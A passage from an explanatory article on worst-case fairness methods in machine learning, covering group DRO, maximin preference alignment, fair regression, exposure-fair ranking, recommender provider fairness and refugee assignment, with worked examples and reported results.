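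This resembles the naive method that jumped around θ = 2.5, but it works because the step size shrinks as the planned number of steps grows, and averaging smooths out the jumps. For convex losses, Abernethy and colleagues prove that after T steps the expected largest loss exceeds the best possible by at most WL/√T, plus a term for sampling error. W is the furthest any allowed settings lie from the starting point, and L is the steepest gradient of any group's loss.

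Halving WL/√T takes four times as many steps. An accelerated version reweights all the groups at each step, much as the adversary does above. Its optimisation error on the training data falls in proportion to 1/T, so halving that error takes only twice as many steps. But it has to process every group's data at each step, while the simpler version calculates a gradient for only one example.

A group whose outcomes are very hard to predict could take up all the samples without improving much. Abernethy and colleagues suggest drawing samples from the whole population with probability p and from the worst-off group otherwise. Raising p shifts the result from minimax towards the ordinary average.

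On two small datasets, active sampling reached solutions similar to those of Diana and colleagues, and the losses of the better-off groups typically rose as the worst group's loss fell. The more informative test used 101,766 hospital records of patients with diabetes, a third of them held back for testing. The model predicted whether a patient would return to hospital, and the groups were age bands. On the held-back records, Abernethy and colleagues' method gave better predictions than ordinary training for the two oldest groups. There was little room for a trade-off on this dataset, so the result is weak evidence about harder cases.

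*Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (2021) addresses the related problem of how to divide a fixed sampling budget among groups so that the resulting classifier does as well as possible for the worst-off group. Abernethy and colleagues object that the assumptions behind its convergence proof often fail in practice.

### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Machine-learning researchers often call the same objective group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. The name reflects a different motive, which is to make a model perform well on any mix of groups, because the developer may not know which mix it will be used on. The worst possible mix consists entirely of the group on which the model performs worst, so the two objectives are identical.

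Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) applied it to neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Their algorithm alternates small gradient steps on the model with multiplicative updates of the group weights, and takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. They found that an earlier method, which picked only the worst group at each step, was sometimes unstable. This doesn't contradict the guarantee for active sampling, because that guarantee covers only convex losses and neural networks have non-convex ones.

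The main difficulty was overfitting, meaning that a model memorises its training examples instead of learning a pattern that applies to new ones. One dataset, Waterbirds, contains 4,795 training photographs. Most of the waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 appear against land. A large network can classify all 4,795 photographs correctly. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so the worst group's loss can hardly be reduced further, even if the network has memorised the 56 photographs.

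The remedy is to prevent a perfect fit by penalising large parameter values or stopping training early. The table gives accuracy on test data. The CelebA task is to recognise hair colour, and its smallest group is blond men. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another.

| Dataset | Training | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO | Overall, group DRO |
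|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 97.4% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 96.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.2% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% | 94.7% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% | 91.8% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% | 82.0% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% | 81.4% |

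Under standard training, group DRO made almost no difference on two of the three datasets. Restricting the model improved group DRO's results on all three, but when the model was trained on average loss, the same restriction worsened results for the worst group on the image tasks. If a model cannot fit all the training data, its average loss is lowest when its mistakes fall on the rare group.

Models still overfit small groups more than large ones. With a strong penalty on Waterbirds, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy for the smallest group and 1.0 point below for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n to the training loss of a group with n examples before taking the maximum. If C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.027 for a group of 5,600. The adjustment raised the worst group's accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered overall accuracy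 from 96.6% to 93.7%. If C is too large, performance improves on the small groups but worsens on the large ones.

A simpler approach is to sample every group equally often and minimise the average loss. After tuning, this came close to group DRO on the image tasks, with worst-group accuracies of 88.0% and 83.3% against 91.4% and 88.9%. On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, against 77.7% for group DRO and 66.4% for ordinary training. Equal sampling sets the weights in advance from group size, which may not match how hard each group is to predict.

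For neural networks, there may be no fixed loss weights that produce the minimax model. Sagawa and colleagues construct a non-convex example with two data points in which the minimax model's largest loss is 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights produces a model whose largest loss is 1.0.

### Developments since 2024

Later work has mostly extended the scheme to settings where data is hard to collect or share. The number of examples group DRO needs generally grows in proportion to the number of groups. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Nguyen, 2024) shows that the main part of this requirement can depend instead on a much smaller number of hard groups, if the rest are clearly easier.

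Bai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization over Decentralized Networks*, treat each data holder, such as a hospital, as a group. Holders exchange model updates with their neighbours instead of pooling their records. In one version, a central server stores only the group weights. Each holder sends the server its current loss on one example and receives its own weight. Earlier decentralised methods altered the objective to make it easier to solve, and their guarantees applied to an average of all the local models, which no holder has. Bai and colleagues keep the original objective and prove that every holder's own model approaches the optimum at a rate of √(log m/T), for m holders and T rounds. The proof requires convex losses.

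Sampling a small group more often also makes it harder to hide whether any one person was in the data, because training uses each member's record more often. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) adapts the method to private training. For nonconvex losses, *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) develops more general algorithms and uses group DRO as an example.

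These methods still need data from small groups. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) finds that the rarest groups limit both model training and the choice of settings such as penalty strength, because developers choose those settings by worst-group performance on held-out data. Small batches also bias estimates of the largest loss, which is a particular problem in training recommender systems.

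The groups can also be sets of problems. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) group mathematics problems by how often a language model currently solves them, and update the groups as the model improves. The adversary compares the average loss in each group, so a common type of problem does not dominate just because it has more examples. Across three model sizes, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose by an average of 10.6% relative to standard training. This is evidence that reweighting helps with hard problems, though it concerns efficiency and not fairness.

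### Language models and conflicting preferences

Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. If a majority and a minority want different things, a single model of their preferences will mostly reflect the majority's. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) instead trains the language model to maximise the lowest reward across groups. *MPO* (2025) describes this method as learning a separate reward model for each set of preferences. In a small test with one preference for positive text and another for short text, the trained model satisfied both.

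Pairwise choices depend only on differences in reward between answers, so adding a constant to all of one group's rewards leaves its preferences unchanged but can change which group counts as worst off.

*APPA* (2026) gives more weight to groups with low past rewards but keeps every group's weight above zero, so no group drops out of training. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) lets the system give different answers to different users. It compares each group's result with the best fixed mix of answers for that group, and its guarantee holds for all groups at once, even when they overlap. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, the best fixed mix would have given the worst-served group 8% more benefit than this method did, and 28% more than a method that ignored groups. Letting groups receive different answers removes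 much of the conflict between them, but it doesn't help when they compete for a limited supply, such as 200 places at a school.

### An explicit solution: clipping the gap

Some worst-case problems have an exact answer that needs no search. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, adjust numerical predictions, such as predicted incomes, so that two groups' predictions are similarly distributed. They sort each group's predictions and compare people at the same rank, for example the median member of each group. The gap at rank u is:

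Δ*(u) = Q₁*(u) − Q₂*(u)

where Q₁* and Q₂* are the original predictions at that rank. The L-infinity limit requires the adjusted gap Δ(u) to lie between −ε and ε at every rank. With only two groups there is one gap per rank, so the maximum here runs over ranks.

The aim is to meet this limit while changing the predictions as little as possible, measured by squared error. If the groups make up fractions r₁ and r₂ of the population, the cost at each rank splits into two parts:

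r₁(Q₁* − Q₁)² + r₂(Q₂* − Q₂)² = (Q̄* − Q̄)² + r₁r₂(Δ* − Δ)²

Here Q̄ is the weighted average of the two groups' predictions. The limit does not restrict this average, so the best choice is to leave it unchanged. That leaves only the gap, and the closest allowed value to Δ* is Δ* itself if it lies within [−ε, ε], and otherwise the nearer end of that interval. The solution therefore clips the gap:

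Δ(u) = min(ε, max(−ε, Δ*(u)))

The new predictions are Q₁ = Q̄* + r₂Δ and Q₂ = Q̄* − r₁Δ.

Suppose the gaps at four equally common ranks are 1, 2, 4 and 9 thousand dollars. Halving the L-infinity norm gives a different result from halving the L2 or L1 norm, where the L2 and L1 norms average over ranks:

| Limit | Gaps after adjustment | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 4, 9 | |
| L-infinity | 1, 2, 4, 4.5 | Clips the largest gap |
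| L2 (p = 2) | 0.5, 1, 2, 4.5 | Halves every gap |
| L1 (p = 1) | 0, 0, 1.5, 6.5 | Subtracts 2.5 from each gap, stopping at zero |

Clipping changes predictions only at ranks where the gap between groups is excessive, so it leaves most people's predictions unchanged. In one simulation by Wang and colleagues, the gap was widest among the highest predictions, and clipping left about 62% of ranks unchanged. It also increased prediction error less than the other two rules when each norm had to fall by half. However, halving the largest gap can leave the average gap almost as wide as before, so this result doesn't show that a worst-case limit generally adds less error.

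The smaller group's prediction changes more. Suppose the gap of 9 is between a prediction of 59 for three-quarters of the population and 50 for the other group. Clipping the gap to 4.5 lowers the first prediction by about 1.1 and raises the second by about 3.4.

With more than two groups, the predictions at each rank must all fit within a band of width ε, so the task is to choose where to put the band. Suppose three groups have predictions of 40, 50 and 60, and ε is 10. If the groups are equal in size, the predictions become 45, 50 and 55. If they make up 20%, 30% and 50% of the population, the band moves up towards the largest group, and the predictions become about 47.1, 50 and 57.1. For squared error and other convex losses, a computer can find the band by searching over one number at each rank, then sort each group's predictions back into order if necessary. An L2 limit is harder with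 several groups, because it applies to all the ranks together and each group belongs to several pairs. Wang and colleagues solve that case by repeated approximation.

In a test of a three-group L2 version on incomes in California, white adults made up about three-quarters of the sample, but the largest gap was between Black and Asian adults at every tolerance. Comparing each group only with white adults would have missed this gap. Setting the tolerance to zero reduced the largest gap on new data by 71%, not 100%, because the adjustment relied on ranks estimated from a different sample.

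The method also requires each person's group at prediction time, because the same original prediction can rank differently in each group. Diana and colleagues note that using protected attributes this way is illegal in some fields, such as credit and insurance. Their minimax method can avoid this problem because it needs group labels only during training.

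## How is it used in ranking and recommendation?

Positions in a ranking differ in value, whereas a school either admits a pupil or doesn't. People read search results and shortlists from the top, and many stop after a few entries, so attention falls steeply with position. Two candidates with almost equal scores can therefore receive very different amounts of attention. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) point out that small differences in score would produce large differences in visibility even if every score were perfectly accurate.

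### From positions to exposure

Researchers usually model attention by giving each position a weight. In *Learning Fair Ranking Policies via Differentiable Optimization of Ordered Weighted Averages*, Dinh, Kotary and Fioretto (2024) use a common formula:

exposure at rank r = 1 / log₂(r + 1)

The first position has a weight of 1, the second 0.63, the third 0.5 and the sixth 0.36. These weights are a convention, and the true drop in attention varies from site to site. A group's exposure is the average weight of the positions its members hold.

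*Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (2018), by Singh and Joachims, includes an example with six job applicants whose probabilities of being relevant to an employer are 0.81, 0.80, 0.79, 0.78, 0.77 and 0.76. Suppose the top two belong to group A, the next two to group B and the last two to group C. Sorting by probability gives these exposures:

| Group | Ranks | Average relevance | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
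| A | 1, 2 | 0.805 | (1 + 0.631)/2 = 0.815 |
| B | 3, 4 | 0.785 | (0.5 + 0.431)/2 = 0.465 |
| C | 5, 6 | 0.765 | (0.387 + 0.356)/2 = 0.372 |

The largest exposure gap between any two groups is 0.815 − 0.372 = 0.44. A's applicants are about 5% more relevant than C's and get 2.2 times as much exposure.

*Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) uses a benchmark other than equal exposure, in which exposure is proportional to merit, defined as relevance to the query. Under this benchmark A should have about 0.56 and C about 0.54, so the sorted ranking is almost as far from it as from equality.

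### Lotteries over rankings

Any single ranking of the six applicants leaves a largest gap of at least 0.21, because one applicant has to come first, but a lottery over rankings can bring the expected gap to zero. In the table, A1 is the more relevant member of group A and A2 is the less relevant. Usefulness is discounted cumulative gain (DCG), the sum of each applicant's relevance multiplied by the weight of their position.

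| Rule | Exposure of A, B, C | Largest gap | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by relevance | 0.815, 0.465, 0.372 | 0.44 | 2.614 |
| A1, B1, C1, C2, B2, A2 | 0.678, 0.509, 0.465 | 0.21 | 2.607 |
| Lottery | 0.551, 0.551, 0.551 | 0 | 2.599 |

The lottery picks one of three rankings with equal probability: A1, B1, C1, A2, B2, C2, or the same pattern starting with B or with C. The lottery reduces usefulness to the employer by only 0.6% because the applicants are so similar.

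With more candidates, a computer can find the best lottery by linear programming. Write Pᵢⱼ for the probability that candidate i gets position j. Every candidate has one position and every position has one candidate, so each row and each column of P must sum to 1. If uᵢ is a candidate's relevance, bⱼ is a position's weight and group g has n_g members, then:

usefulness = Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢPᵢⱼbⱼ

exposure of g = (1/n_g) Σᵢ∈g Σⱼ Pᵢⱼbⱼ

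Both are linear in P, and so is a limit on the gap between any two groups. The software then has to turn the probabilities back into rankings. *End-to-end Learning for Fair Ranking Systems* (2021) cites a theorem by Birkhoff and von Neumann that guarantees this can be done with at most (n − 1)² + 1 rankings of n candidates, or 26 for six applicants.

The lottery is fair only on average. Each of its three rankings has a gap of 0.29, larger than that of the best single ranking. This matters little for a website that answers the same query thousands of times, but an employer who hires once will use only one ranking, and the group that comes last in it may not see the other two as compensation. De Pasquale and colleagues draw a similar distinction between fairness at every step and fairness over time. They favour fairness over time for recommender systems because enforcing it at every step can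 sharply reduce short-term engagement.

### Equal-opportunity ranking

For decisions that happen only once, a better aim is a single ranking that is fair however far down the list someone reads. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (Rastogi and Joachims, 2024) proposes a criterion for this kind of fairness when the ranking decides whom people review and the reviewers make the final choice.

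The motivating example is a college with 500 places and 12,000 applicants. The college has plenty of data on the 10,000 majority applicants, and its model gives 1,000 of them a 0.9 probability of being qualified and the other 9,000 a probability of 0.01. The college has little data on the 2,000 minority applicants, so the model gives each of them a probability of 0.1. These probabilities are accurate on average, so about 200 minority applicants are qualified. But if staff read applications from the highest probability to the lowest, the class will be full before they reach any minority applicants.

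The criterion compares the share of each group's relevant candidates that appear among the top k:

S_g(k) = expected relevant candidates from g in the top k / expected relevant candidates in g

δ(k) = max_g S_g(k) − min_g S_g(k)

A ranking is fair if δ(k) is close to zero for every k. A lottery among all the applicants would equalise these shares on average, and Rastogi and Joachims want to keep that property while still using the model's information. Dividing by the number of relevant candidates in each group also keeps a small group's exclusion from looking minor, as it would if the shortfall were measured in shares of places.

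Their algorithm sorts each group by probability. For each position it considers the best remaining candidate from every group, and chooses the one that leaves δ smallest. At the college, a majority applicant with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.9/990 of that group's qualified applicants, or 0.09%, while a minority applicant adds 0.1/200, or 0.05%. Staff would therefore read about 1.8 minority applications for each majority one. The expected results are:

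| Order of reading | Applications read to fill 500 places | Majority students admitted | Minority students admitted | Share of qualified applicants admitted (majority, minority) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By probability | 556 | 500 | 0 | 51%, 0% |
| In proportion to group size | 652 | 489 | 11 | 49%, 5% |
| Equal opportunity | about 1,300 | 416 | 84 | 42%, 42% |
| Random | about 5,040 | 416 | 84 | 42%, 42% |

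Equal-opportunity ranking gives the same shares as the random order with about a quarter of the reading, but it takes more than twice as much reading as sorting by probability. If staff had time for only 556 applications, they would find about 213 qualified students with equal-opportunity ranking, compared with 500 when sorting by probability. The example is extreme, but it shows that the rule can find far fewer qualified students when review time is fixed and the model's predictions are much less informative for one group.

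Because candidates come one at a time, δ cannot be exactly zero at every position. Rastogi and Joachims prove a limit on it based on a ratio for each group, which is the top candidate's probability of relevance divided by the group's expected number of relevant candidates. δ never exceeds the largest of these ratios. At the college the limit is below 0.1 percentage points, but it can be much looser in a short list. For example, a group with four expected relevant candidates and a top probability of 0.9 allows a gap of 22.5 points.

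Simulations with two groups compared the algorithm with other rules. The gap column below is the sum of |δ(k)| over all positions. The last column shows how much better a ranking is than a random order at identifying relevant candidates, also summed over positions.

| Rule | Gap, model much less certain about one group | Gap, model almost equally certain | Gain over random order, much less certain |
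|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 1.07 | 1.02 | 10.44 |
| By probability | 15.41 | 2.63 | 12.11 |
| In proportion to group size | 11.09 | 2.42 | 10.07 |
| Exposure in proportion to relevance | 9.23 | 3.26 | 11.59 |
| Random | 5.96 | 6.49 | 0 |

The exposure rule does badly here even though it meets its target exactly. It puts one group's confidently accepted candidates at the top, the uncertain group in the middle, and the first group's confidently rejected candidates at the bottom. The averaging problem recurs across positions, because the first group's very high and very low positions offset each other. The two groups' exposures match, but a reviewer who stops early sees hardly anyone from the uncertain group.

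Rastogi and Joachims also ranked people in US census data by their predicted chance of earning over $50,000. Measured against actual incomes, the gap between racial groups stayed near zero in Alabama, with two groups, and low in New York, with four. Their audit of Amazon search results suggested that Amazon might favour its own brands at some positions. They do not consider this conclusive, because Amazon's model may use information that theirs lacked, such as star ratings.

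The method assumes that the probabilities are accurate within each group and that reviewers judge everyone correctly. The first assumption doesn't have to hold exactly. If the model halved every minority applicant's probability, the ranking would stay the same, because the group's expected total would halve too. But errors that affect some members of a group more than others would still distort the ranking, and no ranking can correct for biased reviewers.

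### Sharing the burden among individuals

A rule can satisfy every group limit and still place the whole burden on a few people. *Maxmin-Fair Ranking* (García-Soriano and Bonchi, 2021) keeps the group limits as fixed constraints and applies maximin to individuals.

Their example has eight people, who in order of merit are two men, a woman, two men and three women. For every k from three up, each gender must fill at least half of the top k positions, rounded down. The best positions the men can then hold are 1, 2, 5 and 7, instead of 1, 2, 4 and 5, so together they lose at least three places. The valid ranking closest to merit moves the fourth person down one place and the fifth down two, and leaves the first two men where they are. No single valid ranking can make the worst loss smaller than two places.

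A lottery over valid rankings can. García-Soriano and Bonchi give one with four rankings in which each man loses 0.75 places on average, an equal share of the three. (One of the rankings contains a misprint. As published it costs the fifth person 1.25 places, and swapping its last two names restores 0.75.)

Their full method applies leximin to each person's expected result. They tested it on the Indian engineering entrance exam scores of the top 1,000 men and the top 1,000 women. When women had to hold about 30% of every top k, the person who lost most fell 358 places under the best single ranking, and 186 places on average under the lottery. The ranking's DCG was about 0.9% lower. Publishing the lottery in advance would let candidates check their odds, which may make the randomness easier to accept.

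García-Soriano and Bonchi prove that when there are only two groups, or when the group limits are all upper limits, their lottery also meets a much stricter standard than maximin: it dominates every other valid lottery in the generalised Lorenz sense. One distribution dominates another if, for every k, the k worst-off people have at least as much in total. The lottery therefore also has the smallest spread between the best- and worst-treated person. Often neither of two distributions dominates. For example, benefits of (1, 5, 6) and (2, 3, 7) have running totals of (1, 6, 12) and (2, 5, 12). The second distribution is better under maximin because its worst-off person gets 2 rather than 1, but it does not dominate the first because its two worst-off people get less in total.

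*Two-Sided Fairness in Rankings via Lorenz Dominance* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) applies the Lorenz dominance test to both the users who receive recommendations and the items that compete for exposure. Its method maximises a sum of concave functions, such as square roots, of everyone's benefit. Like prioritarianism, this gives the worse off extra weight but not absolute priority. It rules out any ranking that another one dominates, but the platform must still decide how strongly to favour the worse off.

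### A minimum wage for providers

Online shops and news sites rank millions of items for millions of users, and the groups that compete for attention are often sellers, publishers or categories. In *Bridging Jensen Gap for Max-Min Group Fairness Optimization in Recommendation*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the aim as a "minimum wage" for every group. Let c be 1 if user u clicked on or bought item i and 0 otherwise, and let ĉ be the model's predicted score. The model must solve:

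minimise −Σ c log ĉ subject to max_g L_g ≤ M

L_g is the same loss restricted to group g's items in users' recommendation lists, multiplied by a weight for the group. If an item belongs to several groups, such as a film that is both action and drama, its loss is split equally among them. The cap M therefore limits how badly the model may predict interest in any group's items, which protects their exposure only indirectly.

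Large recommenders train on mini-batches, small random portions of the data. This works for an ordinary loss because the batch losses add up to the total. A worst-group objective does not add up in this way. Xu and colleagues show that their constrained problem is equivalent to minimising a weighted sum of the groups' total losses, each raised to a power of at least 1. Suppose the power is 2 and a group's total loss is 4:

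| How the loss falls across batches | Sum of squared batch losses |
|---|---|
| One batch of 4 | 16 |
| Two batches of 2 | 8 |
| Batches of 3 and 1 | 10 |
| Four batches of 1 | 4 |

The correct value is 16, and smaller batches give a lower figure. Xu and colleagues call the difference the Jensen gap. The gap matters because it can differ between groups. Two groups with the same total loss can score 8 and 10 merely because their losses fell differently across the batches, and training then favours one group over the other. An error that shrank every group's figure by the same factor would not change which model was best. With smaller batches or more groups, each batch contains fewer examples from each group, so chance affects the figures more. In simulations with 1,000 users and 1,000 items, the distance from the optimum grew as batches got smaller and as the number of groups rose.

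Their algorithm, FairDual, searches for group weights, as other minimax methods do. Once the weights are fixed, the objective is an ordinary weighted sum, and the batches add up again. For each batch, FairDual:

1. multiplies each example's loss by its group's current weight and takes a gradient step on the model;
2. estimates how much ranking score each group is receiving, using a random sample of items;
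3. subtracts this from what the group is still owed;
4. raises the weights of groups that are behind and lowers those of groups that are ahead, smoothing the change with information from earlier batches.

The running account of what each group is owed carries over from batch to batch, so one unusual batch has little effect. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the remaining gap that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√B for batches of size B, so halving the bound takes batches about four times as large. The bound also grows with the square of the number of groups.

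FairDual was tested on news from Microsoft and on books and electronics from Amazon. The table shows results for lists of five recommendations from a system based on a language model. Accuracy is measured by nDCG, and the fairness score is the total ranking score of the worst-off 20% of groups. Both are percentages, and higher is better. The middle column gives the best result among five other fairness methods, so the method may differ between rows.

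| | No fairness rule | Best of the other methods | FairDual |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, accuracy | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.15 |
| News, worst-off groups | 1.63 | 2.25 | 2.82 |
| Books, accuracy | 2.99 | 2.94 | 3.11 |
| Books, worst-off groups | 8.44 | 8.68 | 8.90 |
| Electronics, accuracy | 4.61 | 4.65 | 5.08 |
| Electronics, worst-off groups | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

FairDual came first on both measures, as it also did for lists of 10 and 20. The methods it beat include the active sampling of Abernethy and colleagues, which on books left the worst-off groups with 6.80, less than they had with no fairness rule.

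The fairness rule made the recommendations more accurate, which Xu and colleagues attribute to popularity bias, the tendency of recommenders to over-promote items that are already popular. On the news data, accuracy rose as they strengthened the fairness term and fell once it became too strong. The fairness results are weaker evidence for a worst-case rule than they appear, because the score covers a fifth of the groups and could improve even if the worst-off group became worse off.

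A platform that changes its fairness target has to retrain FairDual. In *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead leave the recommender unchanged and train a small additional network that raises or lowers each item's score. They also set separate targets for exposure between groups and within them, because a system can look fair overall while large differences remain at both levels. For example, if 50 small sellers form one group, the group can meet its minimum exposure even when one seller receives all of it and the other 49 receive none.

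### Ordered weighted averages

With many groups, the maximum depends only on the worst-off group, while a sum of gaps can improve even as one group falls far behind. Dinh and colleagues use an ordered weighted average, which lies between the two. It sorts the groups' exposures from lowest to highest and multiplies them by decreasing weights that sum to 1. With three groups, weights of (1, 0, 0) give maximin, and equal weights give the plain average.

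With weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the six applicants sorted by relevance score 0.372/2 + 0.465/3 + 0.815/6 = 0.48. The best single ranking scores 0.52 and the lottery scores 0.55. The system chooses the lottery over rankings that maximises:

(1 − λ) × usefulness + λ × ordered weighted average of group exposures

To solve this, the algorithm starts from the ranking by relevance. In each round, it adds a bonus to the scores of items from groups with low exposure and sorts again. The bonuses resemble those in the New York school study, except that the algorithm recalculates them every round. The final lottery is a weighted mix of all the sorted lists, so the algorithm does not have to convert a matrix of probabilities into rankings. For long lists, it was more than ten times as fast as an earlier method based on linear programming.

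Dinh and colleagues tested the method on web search data with three to seven groups, and found that fairness among more groups reduced the rankings' usefulness more. The groups were bands of a page-quality score, so the experiment shows that the method can handle many groups but not how it affects people. Dinh and colleagues report that the linear-programming method mostly failed with more than two groups because its constraints had no solution. The constraints alone can't explain this, since a completely random order gives every group the average exposure and so always satisfies them.

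Unequal group sizes cause a problem that does not appear with bands of equal size. Suppose group S has one item and group L has nine, and the weights are 2/3 for the group with lower exposure and 1/3 for the other. Equal exposure gives both groups 0.454, which is also the score. Always putting S first gives S an exposure of 1 and L an exposure of 0.394, for a score of 0.596. The ordered weighted average is therefore higher with a gap of 0.61 than with perfect equality, because S's large gain lowers the exposure of each item in L only slightly. The lower group's weight would have to be at least nine times the higher group's to prevent this. Maximin selects equality here whatever the group sizes.

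### What counts as a good score

Whether a gap of 0.25 is good depends on which gaps are possible. For the six applicants, every single ranking has a gap between 0.21 and 0.44, so 0.25 is close to the best available. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, finds that researchers often propose fairness measures without checking which recommendations would produce the best and worst scores, or whether the measure is always defined. For example, the share used in equal-opportunity ranking is undefined if a group has no relevant candidates, because it involves division by zero. An evaluator should therefore report the best and worst achievable scores alongside the actual score.

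More recent work questions whether exposure is the right measure when a ranking is used to block people. *Yielding Fairness*, by Tavory, Bar and colleagues at Meta (2026), studies systems that screen accounts, such as those of insurance customers or borrowers, that bring a platform both value and losses. The platform limits how much value it will give up by blocking accounts. Within that limit, it prevents the most loss by blocking the accounts with the least value per unit of loss.

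Suppose the total value of blocked accounts can be at most 100. One account has a value of 100 and an expected loss of 12, and five others each have a value of 20 and an expected loss of 10. The platform blocks the five, which prevents an expected loss of 50. Each of their owners can object that a more harmful account got through because it was worth more. Blocking the most harmful accounts first would use up the whole limit on the large account and prevent an expected loss of only 12.

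Tavory and colleagues count a block as open to objection if an accepted alternative rule, such as ranking by harm, would have let the account through with the same loss of value. They compare how often this happens in two groups. The groups can differ on this measure even when they are blocked at equal rates, because every block in one group may be open to objection while some in the other are not. With more than two groups, the same method can limit several gaps at once.

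The platform can reduce objections by adding a penalty for every block that is open to objection. Tavory and colleagues tested whether penalties that differ by group narrow the gap more than a single penalty for everyone. Policies had to keep at least 95% of the original loss prevention on the data used to select them. On average, group-specific penalties closed an additional 22% of the original gap across seven data sources and 9% across ten, but neither result was statistically significant. The typical effect ranged from closing 54% more of the gap for Australian motor insurance to closing 88% less for Norwegian car insurance. It therefore makes sense to try the single penalty first, particularly as the platform doesn't need to know anyone's group when it makes a decision.

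## How is it used to share out scarce places and services?

A website can redistribute attention with every new search, but an agency that assigns refugee families to towns or pupils to schools usually decides once, and it cannot split a place. The refugee results below come from simulations on real records, and the power-cut results come from simulated damage to a standard test grid. The results on school places and facility sites are mathematical proofs with no data. None of the results describes a worst-case rule that an agency uses.

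### A target for each group of refugees

Where a country settles refugees strongly affects whether they find work. Some resettlement agencies use models that predict a person's chance of finding a job in each location from traits such as age, education and language skills. An algorithm then recommends assignments that maximise total expected employment without exceeding each location's capacity.

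Freund, Lykouris and colleagues (2023), in *Group fairness in dynamic refugee assignment*, show how this can disadvantage a whole group. In their example, two groups of 50 refugees have these chances of finding work in two locations with 50 places each:

| | Location 1 | Location 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 70% |
| Group B | 20% | 10% |

Compared with Location 2, Location 1 raises the chance of finding work by 20 percentage points for group A but only 10 for group B. Total employment is therefore highest when all of A goes to Location 1 and all of B goes to Location 2. The expected number of people who find work is then 45 + 5 = 50.

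Freund and colleagues instead set a minimum average employment probability for each group, and maximise total employment subject to those targets. They consider three ways to set them:

- The random rule uses the average the group would get if the agency assigned people at random.
- The proportionally optimised rule gives the group its proportional share of the places in every location, and uses the best average it could reach with them.
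- The maximin rule uses the highest average that every group can reach at once, so all groups have the same target.

In the example, the first two rules both set targets of 80% for A and 15% for B. These targets can be met only by splitting each location's places evenly between the groups, and expected employment falls to 47.5 people. Maximin sets a target of 20% for both groups. B can reach it only if all its members go to Location 1, which lowers expected employment to 45.

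Freund and colleagues score an assignment by dividing each group's average by its target and taking the lowest ratio. When the agency simply maximises employment, group B's ratio is 0.67 under the random rule and 0.5 under maximin.

### Deciding before the next family arrives

If an agency knew in advance who would arrive during the year, it could meet the targets by solving a linear program, apart from some rounding. In practice it has to place people as they arrive. If it always uses the best location, the good locations fill up early, but if it holds places back for a group, members of that group may never arrive. The targets also depend on who arrives, so the agency doesn't know exactly what they are when it places people. Freund and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm can reliably come close to both the maximin targets computed in hindsight and the best total employment those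 targets allow. They therefore judge each group's outcome against its hindsight target or the expected value of that target, whichever is lower.

Their algorithms build on bid price control, a method from airline seat sales. It gives a place in each location a price μ, which reflects how much employment later arrivals would lose if that place were gone. Each person goes to the location with the highest w − μ, where w is their predicted chance of work there. The first fair version adds an amplifier λ for the person's group:

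(1 + λ)w − μ

The amplifier is higher for groups whose targets are harder to meet. Suppose someone has a 50% chance of finding work in a popular town with a price of 0.2, and a 35% chance in a second town with a price of zero. Without an amplifier, the scores are 0.30 and 0.35, so the person goes to the second town. With an amplifier of λ = 0.5, the scores are 0.55 and 0.525, so the person goes to the popular town. The prices and amplifiers are dual values, like the group weights in the school's linear program.

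Amplifiers work well for large groups, whose averages are fairly predictable. In a group of three, one poor placement can pull the average below the target, and a member who arrives late may find the best locations full. A second version therefore keeps some places in reserve at every location. When someone arrives, it checks whether their group is still likely to meet its target if all later members get their best locations. If not, the person gets their own best location, using a reserved place if necessary. Each group can use only a limited number of reserved places, so that some remain for late arrivals from other groups.

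In the first version, the limit on a group's shortfall shrinks as that group grows, so very small groups get almost no guarantee. In the second, the limit shrinks as the total number of arrivals grows, whatever the group's size, but the proof applies only when that total is large.

### What the targets cost in employment

Freund and colleagues tested the algorithms on records from 2016. The American data covered 1,175 cases in 26 groups by country of origin, some with only one or a few members. The Dutch data covered 1,543 cases, which they grouped first by age and then by education. They set each location's capacity to the number of cases it had received that year and drew 50 random sequences of arrivals from the records.

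The table shows total expected employment under maximin targets, as a percentage of what an agency with perfect foresight and no targets could achieve.

| Method | Netherlands, by age | Netherlands, by education | US, by country of origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 46% | 46% | 67% |
| Bid prices, no targets | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| With amplifiers | 96% | 98% | 98% |
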